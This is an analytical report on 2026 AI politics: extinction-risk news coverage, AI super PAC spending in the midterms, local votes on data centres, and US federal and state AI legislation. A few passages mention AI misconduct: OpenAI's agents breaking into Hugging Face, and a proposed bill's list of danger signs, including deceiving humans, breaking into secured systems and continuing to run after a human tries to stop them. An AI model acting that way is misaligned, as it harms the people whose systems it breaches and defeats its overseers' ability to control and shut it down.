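Mentions of extinction in the Courier have doubled, both in number and as a share of the whole newspaper. But their share of its AI coverage has halved, because that coverage grew faster. The Courier used to run five articles about products and investment for each one that mentioned extinction, and now it runs fifteen.

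Which figure matters depends on how people read. Someone who follows AI and reads 40 articles about it each year would see the risk of extinction mentioned four times in the first year and twice in the later one. Someone who reads 500 Courier articles a year, whatever the subject, would see it mentioned once in the first year and twice in the later one. Product news therefore displaces the warnings mainly for people who already follow AI. When AI coverage grows rapidly, the general public can see more warnings even if they make up a smaller share of that coverage.

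### Who gets quoted

In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the articles were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as were based on academic sources and six times as many as were based on government sources. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* instead gives 33% as industry's share of individual sources, which counts each source once regardless of how many articles quote it.

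The imbalance appears to have outlasted the arrival of ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, which looks at more recent stories, also found that journalists relied on people at commercial technology companies as both subjects and quoted sources. In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Felix Simon, who researches journalism and AI, said that reporters tend to take developers' claims at face value. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, added that news outlets rarely go back to check whether a product worked as described.

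Academics are not always independent of the industry. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, an article in The Conversation drawing on research in Canada, says that computer scientists appear in the news as both experts and promoters of their field, and rarely answer for failed predictions.

Counting quoted sources is a poor way to measure whether news coverage conveys the warnings about superintelligence, because some executives who promote AI also warn about it. A researcher classifying sources would probably label Hubinger, who works for Anthropic, as industry and Coxon, who had just left, as independent. The study would then place them in opposing camps, although they had given much the same warning.

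### September 2026 as a media event

Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention than earlier ones. The most precise figures come from X, where he posted his warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put his views at over 110 million the next day. Lichtenberg compares him with Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. The Wikipedia and book figures below come from Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, and the search figure from Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?*

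| Measure | September 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Views of a resignation post on X | Over 110 million for Coxon | 6.1 million for Leike, about 1 million for Sharma |
| Visits to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI | More than ten times as many, a record | The article's usual traffic |
| Google searches for "will AI kill us all" | Up by more than 5,000% | August 2026 |
| Sales of Soares's book | More in one day | A usual week |

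All four figures measure the audience's interest, so none shows how many articles journalists wrote. They are also less exact than they look. X counts a view each time it displays a post, and one person can account for several views, so Lichtenberg goes too far when he treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts. Published view counts for Coxon range from 24 million for a single post to more than 170 million for the thread. A 5,000% rise in searches means 51 times as many, which could be an increase from 100 to 5,100 or from 100,000 to 5.1 million.

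Television followed within a week. On 14 September NBC's morning programme opened with the words "Doomsday warning!", according to Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026). *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) reports that AI also led the evening news on all three big American networks. By then the networks were covering the companies' leaders as well as Coxon, because Amodei had published his call for slower development that weekend. Both columns come from conservative critics who thought ABC and NBC were spreading panic. They are good evidence of what led those programmes, but neither gives the subject's total airtime over the month.

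Even a full count of the coverage would mix support with ridicule. Decoding Fox News (2026), in *Fox News*, summarised 20 hours of that network's output in the week to 20 September and found it defending the AI industry against the warnings. A coder counting mentions of extinction would count those segments together with ABC's. The Wall Street Journal's article on the panic described the belief that AI will cause extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. Few researchers are certain of extinction, but a large share of those AI Impacts surveyed gave it or a comparable catastrophe at least a 10% chance, so serious concern is not fringe.

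Media critics criticized the quality of the coverage. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused reporters of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage left readers with too few answers.

Commentators abroad took the warnings seriously too. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reviewed American, German, British and Chinese outlets and reported that commentators did not dispute there was a problem, though some suspected the executives' motives. The Chinese response treated the matter as a new version of the Cold War. A writer in Der Spiegel said that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as publicity, but that attacks by AI agents had changed the situation. Because editors selected the pieces,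 the review cannot show how typical these views were.

### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was right. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, so Coxon spoke to people who already disliked the industry. But Sharma resigned in February, just as opinion was turning, and reached about a hundredth of Coxon's audience. The Hugging Face break-in in July may have made more difference, because it gave people a real event to connect with the fear. It was not enough by itself, since most participants in Engagious's focus groups that August had never heard of it.

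Chance may also have played a part. According to research that Lichtenberg cites, which accounts share a post first can decide which of two nearly identical warnings spreads. If so, another resignation with the same message might attract little notice.

Some of Coxon's critics suspected a campaign. Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, reported that a communications firm whose clients have included Yudkowsky had worked on Coxon's media appearances. The firm had emailed to try to book him for an interview on 9 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with third parties on the campaign. He told the Wall Street Journal that nobody could manufacture such a response. Help with bookings could explain some of his interviews, but hardly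 why his post spread so much further than earlier ones.

### Whether the attention lasted

The previous wave of attention had faded by March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalled that more than 30,000 people had once signed an open letter demanding a pause, and asked why talk of the apocalypse had stopped. It is harder to say whether the wave of September 2026 was fading by November. *NYTimes Out* (2026), published on the conservative site Twitchy, mocked the New York Times for a guide to discussing "A.I. doom" with relatives at Thanksgiving, and Wired for an article about families fighting over AI. Editors evidently expected readers to recognise the subject eleven weeks after Coxon resigned, but two holiday features are very little evidence of how much coverage there was.

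A proper test would follow the same outlets each week from August to the end of November, counting articles that mention extinction and all articles about AI. It would also separate reports that endorse the warning from those that reject it. If mentions fell back to August's level while AI coverage stayed high, the increase in September was temporary. If they settled at a higher level, the advocates gained regular repetition of their warning, which the five headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could not provide.

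## Elections, campaign money and the weight voters give AI

Election results are a better measure than polls of how much AI matters to voters, because voters have to weigh it against every other issue. In November 2026 Americans elected a new Congress after the first national campaign in which AI companies and their critics both spent heavily. Many voters cared about AI, especially data centres, but nothing in the results shows that fear of extinction decided a race.

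### What voters put first

In AP-NORC's poll, Americans ranked human control of AI well above competition with China as a goal for government policy. But they worry more about familiar threats than about runaway machines. Quinnipiac found more people worried about misuse by humans than about AI agents acting on their own, and in the ABC poll about twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. "Human control" is also a broad phrase, so someone who only wants a doctor rather than a program to make the final diagnosis would call it important.

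AI has to compete with every other issue for voters' attention. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that in CNN's exit poll, 39% of voters named the economy as their top concern, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. Those shares add up to 100%, so either CNN did not offer AI as an answer or almost nobody chose it. When Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, asked what drove people's votes and included AI as an answer, it came last at 1%, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

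NBC's exit poll produced a much higher figure, but NBC asked a broader question. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of NBC's respondents called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. A voter can have several major concerns but only one top concern, so someone who voted mainly on prices, and who blamed a data centre for part of her electricity bill, would count towards NBC's 56% but not Buchanan's 1%. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so its figure cannot show how many people were thinking only of data centres.

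The CBS exit poll suggests that an issue voters call a "major factor" may have little effect on how they vote. More than half of voters described data centres that way, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and big majorities did not want one in their community. Most Republicans opposed having one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. They agreed with the Democrats who campaigned against data centres, but didn't care enough about the issue to change sides.

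Politicians can still be free to regulate AI even if voters give it a low priority. When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. On these numbers, few voters would reward a politician for regulating AI, and even fewer would punish her for it.

### Who paid for the campaigns

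Most of the money came through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with federal law overriding state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. One of its arms, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

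Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour rules the donors oppose, and giving to allies in both parties. Legislators who have seen a colleague lose this way may drop a bill even if no one spends money against them.

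Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and push for stricter rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. However, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC that campaigned for Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, according to filings covered in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The nonprofit may have used other donors' money, but a donor who pays for a group's other work makes such transfers easier.

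Guardrails Alliance is smaller and more hostile to the industry. Democratic organisers founded it in June 2026 with support from technology workers, and it campaigns for workers' rights as well as safety rules. Axios put the group's cash in July at nearly $400,000.

None of this money funded a campaign for a pause. Bloomberg's account of the election, carried by NDTV Profit (2026), calls both large networks "unabashed promoters of AI". If every candidate backed by Public First had won, it would have been a victory for audits and disclosure, which many advocates of caution want but some consider far too little.

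### Why the spending totals differ

Reports of the campaign gave totals ranging from about $50 million to more than $140 million. The largest figure is the amount Leading the Future announced it had raised, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit reports what each network spent. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, relies on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency super PACs must report to. Sataua uses a tracker by Molly White, a researcher who follows technology money in politics.

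| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April 2026 |
| Over $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own account |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' spending for or against federal candidates, in FEC filings up to 6 November |
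| $50.7 million | The two large networks' spending on primaries alone |

Some of the gap is the difference between what a group announces and what it files. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) says that Leading the Future's network claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported raising $50.3 million. Affiliates, including a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, could hold the rest.

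The two networks alone spent at least $117 million, well above the $72.3 million in the FEC filings, even though the filings also include smaller groups. The FEC figure covers only spending to elect or defeat named federal candidates, so it leaves out salaries, advertisements about issues, and state races. Both sides also put money into state races, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (August 2026). Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Florida's next governor. The filings can also be opaque. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, the network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog group believes broke disclosure rules.

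The filings are still the best source for comparing the two sides, because both had to follow the same rules. Gage attributes $27.9 million of the $72.3 million to Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million to groups that want stricter rules. The industry's network raised more but spent less on federal races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. So money alone can't explain any defeat the advocates suffered at the polls. Both sides also spent little by the standards of 2026, when Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

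### Bores, Graham, Rutinel and Wiener

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and Fortune (2026) put the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote.

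Leading the Future's supporters could fairly call Bores's defeat their biggest success, but it is hard to attribute to their money when his side spent about twice as much. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so his win was not a vote against AI regulation. Afterwards he told the companies behind both camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The contest may have done Leading the Future more harm than good. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later distanced himself from it. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". By late October the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Sledge's interviewees thought the groups had realised how unpopular the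 industry was.

The main exception was South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a linked super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". Andrews's technology policies included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, so her victory isn't evidence of how voters view superintelligence.

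Two state legislators who wrote AI laws won seats in Congress. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated the Republican Gabe Evans after making his record on AI central to his campaign. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, and another pro-regulation super PAC had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. In California, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who won, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

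Rutinel's and Wiener's victories matter most because they make Leading the Future's threat less credible. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that the network wanted to scare lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". After Bores lost, a state legislator might have believed that writing an AI law ends a career, but that is harder to believe with Rutinel and Wiener in Congress.

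### 41 of 48 against 10 of 17

Both networks claimed success. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, had a much higher success rate, but success rates depend mostly on which races a group enters.

Suppose that a candidate in a safe seat has a 97% chance of winning and one in a close race has a 50% chance, and that campaign money makes no difference at all. Two imaginary groups choose their races differently:

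| | Mostly safe seats | Mostly close races |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seats entered | 40 | 5 |
| Expected wins in them | 38.8 | 4.9 |
| Close races entered | 8 | 12 |
| Expected wins in them | 4 | 6 |
| Expected wins in total | 42.8 of 48 | 10.9 of 17 |
| Success rate | 89% | 64% |

These rates are close to the real ones, although neither imaginary group changed any votes. The split between safe and close seats is invented, but Leading the Future did put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Its record in the primaries looked even better. According to a report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of its 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two were still awaiting their primaries.

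Easy races inflated Fairshake's win rate. It said its candidates won 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that they won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also counts the competitive general-election races that had a result by the morning after the vote. Crypto and AI groups had spent money in 12 of them, and their side lost nine. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Both comparisons may mislead readers about AI, because they pool two industries. Most of the losing money was the $64 million that crypto groups spent in Ohio's Senate race, spending that had nothing to do with AI policy.

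Sorting the 12 races by the AI groups involved gives a clearer result. Alliance for a Better Future, which appears in the table, is a conservative group that Gage lists as an ally of Leading the Future.

| AI groups that spent money | Races | Wins for their candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None, only crypto groups | Senate in Ohio and Texas; Wisconsin's 1st district | 0 of 3 |
| Leading the Future's network or Alliance for a Better Future | Senate in South Carolina, Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas; North Carolina's 1st district | 0 of 6 |
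| Public First's network | Senate in Nebraska; Colorado's 8th district; Alabama's 2nd district | 2 of 3 |

The tally also depends on which races are counted. Sataua's list of close contests includes Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future backed the winner, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the loser. It also includes Montana's 1st, where Leading the Future's candidate conceded. With those two added, the industry's side won one of eight races and Public First won two of four. The figure of 41 of 48 gives the opposite impression, but 12 races are too few to show that one side's money or message worked better.

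### A Democratic wave

Party affiliation explains these results better than AI does. Eleven of White's 12 races, all but Nebraska's, were between a Democrat and a Republican, and the Democrat won every one. Leading the Future's side lost all six of its races in the table because it had backed Republicans. The Republican backed by Public First in Alabama also lost, even though his district had been redrawn to favour his party. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost.

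The swing to Democrats extended far beyond the races that drew AI money. They won control of Congress and had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures by 5 November (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). CNN's exit poll put Trump's approval at 38%. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the party's voters as united against Trump but split over which issues matter most. A Democrat who promised to regulate AI and won may therefore have won for some other reason.

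AI may still have added to the wave. Chow (2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats, and their candidates in Texas and Ohio campaigned on it. In Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes says her party's message on AI put voters off and that "'beat China' did not resonate at all". She had no partisan reason to say so, and her view fits the AP-NORC result on competition with China. But nobody has published an estimate of how many votes the issue changed.

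Contests within one party would be a fairer test because the national swing cannot decide them, but their results were mixed. Public First's candidate Valerie Foushee narrowly won her primary in North Carolina, while Bores lost his. Leading the Future's candidate Jesse Jackson Jr. lost in Illinois. In November, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez lost his seat after Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him, although Democrats won almost everywhere that year. Gage reports that all 11 candidates opposed by Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, lost. Gomez's defeat is more interesting than the others because most of the races named in other reports were against Republicans.

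Voters can also hardly judge an argument they never heard. Fortune (2026) found that during the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto groups' advertisements only occasionally alluded to their industries and instead promised to fight Trump. Such a campaign can help elect a friendly candidate, but its success cannot show whether the public accepts the case for light regulation or rejects the case for caution.

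### Data centres on the ballot

Local votes on data centres avoid the problem of party, because people voted on a proposal rather than a candidate. On 3 November, 41 such measures were on ballots in ten states, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta's breakdown shows that the 40 were quite different from one another:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
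| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large centres only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month halt | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a voter veto or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards construction | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

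Other counts differ slightly, but the direction is the same in each. Engadget, writing the morning after, reported 45 measures, and NDTV Profit says 43 cities voted for restrictions.

The margins were large. In Ohio, 79% of voters in Sunbury approved a ban on large data centres and 87% in Perry approved restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Newsweek's panel that Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed. These results are stronger evidence of what people want than any congressional race, though they come from places where opponents had organised. Ohio accounted for 21 of them, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which opposes a national ban but would leave such decisions to local communities. By Bonatesta's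 list, Ohioans approved 15 limits and rejected six proposals that favoured data centres. More than 200 projects are planned or under construction in the state, so its voters had unusually good reason to care.

Their reasons had little to do with superintelligence. People told WVXU they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution, heavy water use and secret dealings between officials and developers. In Buchanan's focus groups, some called the centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Most of these objections would also apply to a data centre that ran only video streaming. The AI Policy Institute's June survey had already suggested that many opponents would accept a centre that came with safety rules and job protections.

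Local measures against data centers also do little to slow frontier AI. Many apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period such as 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and state law often protects projects already approved. A company that cannot build in Trenton, Ohio, can look for another town or country. Cato mentions that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. If enough places refuse, electricity and land will cost more and development might slow somewhat. But no local measure restricts what a company may train or requires it to show that a model is safe.

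### Extinction on the campaign trail

The election result is not evidence for or against the argument about extinction. No published exit-poll question mentions superintelligence. In response to NBC's broadest question, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good, but they could hold that view because of jobs, deepfakes or children's use of chatbots.

The subject did come up in some campaigns. In his victory speech after a decisive win, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff, a possible presidential candidate, attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own products could end humanity. He used the warning to criticize the companies rather than to call for a halt, but he evidently saw no political risk in repeating it.

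Advocates can make a reasonable case that anger over data centres and fear of superintelligence have a common source. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". The CBS exit poll also found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are the ones who oppose data centres. If that unease drives the opposition, advocates may be able to turn it into support for stronger rules, but if electricity bills drive it, a company could remove much of it by paying for its own power station.

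Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed have already departed from its position. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its largest beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". The count of 41 industry victories in Congress includes McAdams, although he has not shown loyalty to the industry.

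But opponents of regulation need fewer allies than supporters do. A bill must pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto, so a determined minority can block or dilute it. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, told people serious about regulating AI that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

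## Laws and executive policy in the United States

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law governing how companies train or release frontier models. Presidents had set federal policy by executive order, which a successor can cancel immediately, and a few states had adopted binding rules. The advocates' best result in Washington was that Congress repeatedly declined to override those state rules, although the White House and much of the industry wanted it to.

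### Federal policy by executive order

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first federal measure to single out the most capable models. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) had to disclose the training run and the results of its safety tests to the government. No model known at the time had crossed that threshold. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

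Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, was published in July 2025. It listed more than 90 actions, including faster permits for data centres, fewer federal rules and more exports of American AI. Under the plan, agencies were also to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI, which advocates of caution had long wanted. But the plan placed no duty on developers.

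Executive policy in 2026 also relied on voluntary participation. An executive order in June created a process through which developers may show their models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models and rejects "overly burdensome" regulation, though it includes some national security measures.

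After the summer's break-ins, the White House asked the companies for promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes it as a promise to "self-police". Trump himself called the accord "morally binding", and a signatory that dismisses its auditor breaks only a promise. The accord therefore ranks as a voluntary pledge, even though the outside auditor might suggest the third rung.

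Trump had also announced an AI Force and a "czar" to lead federal policy. In October he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, as czar, and the AI Force became the Super Intelligence Force. It can coordinate agencies, but it would need a law authorizing it to impose new duties on developers.

### The attempts to override state laws

In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. H.R. 5388, a bill with a temporary moratorium, was introduced in September and never left committee, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). Two months later Republicans were promoting similar language, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers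 try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They hoped to attach it to a defence bill, but that bill became law without it.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge these laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission said in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects to each step, arguing that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). By the end of November no court had settled the matter.

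Pressure can work without a court ruling, however. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court decided the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on notices to the public. Butler's group says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The original dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, so its replacement is weak evidence about superintelligence policy. Polis had also doubted the original since he signed it, and the lawsuits may only have hurried him.

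More recent bills would impose federal duties on the industry in exchange for fewer state ones. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the length of the override, saying at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

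The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the two members introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In return, those developers would have to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Of the bills with support from both parties, this one would give the government the clearest power to stop a particular model, though only if the secretary were willing to declare an emergency.

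After the midterms, Trahan began to rewrite it. Under her "floor preemption", federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave stronger ones in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A floor would give companies much less of what they wanted from the trade, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

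### What the states require

California nearly adopted a stronger rule before any of this. SB 1047, which Scott Wiener wrote as a state senator, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. These requirements put the bill on the audit rung, with an added but limited power to block a release. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that judging models by size and cost would miss smaller ones in dangerous uses and give the public a false sense of security.

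A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and leave employees free to disclose dangers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. The state can therefore enforce a commitment such as "we will stop training if a test shows X" if a company includes it in its framework. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

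New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires much the same documents, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and sets up an office to oversee them. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed this clause. In both states, the governor refused to accept a power to block releases.

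In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Two California bills from 2025 show what such oversight might involve. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. This arrangement is weaker than a mandatory audit, because a developer could forgo the protection and decline certification. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and let people report an auditor's misconduct.

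These laws are a tiny part of what states do about AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many of those concern deepfakes, chatbots or the state's own software. The industry doesn't always win at this level either. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, SB 5, but he signed it.

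### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), the strongest measure on superintelligence anyone has put before Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause work on less capable systems, and require licences when the pause ended. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

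The bill's definition of artificial superintelligence changed within three weeks. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognition across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president said the model might qualify as AGI. Under that wording, Astra could have been illegal from its release. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the announcement of 23 September, under which a system must exceed human cognition across most domains. A second, separate test covers any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

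Another clause, which may matter sooner, bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. The list also includes the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. An adviser who helped draft the bill said the purpose was to prevent recursive self-improvement, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. Crowell & Moring add breaking into secured systems and continuing to run after a human tries to stop the system, though they present the list as the definition of superintelligence. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then, so the clause could cover existing models, depending on how regulators read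 it.

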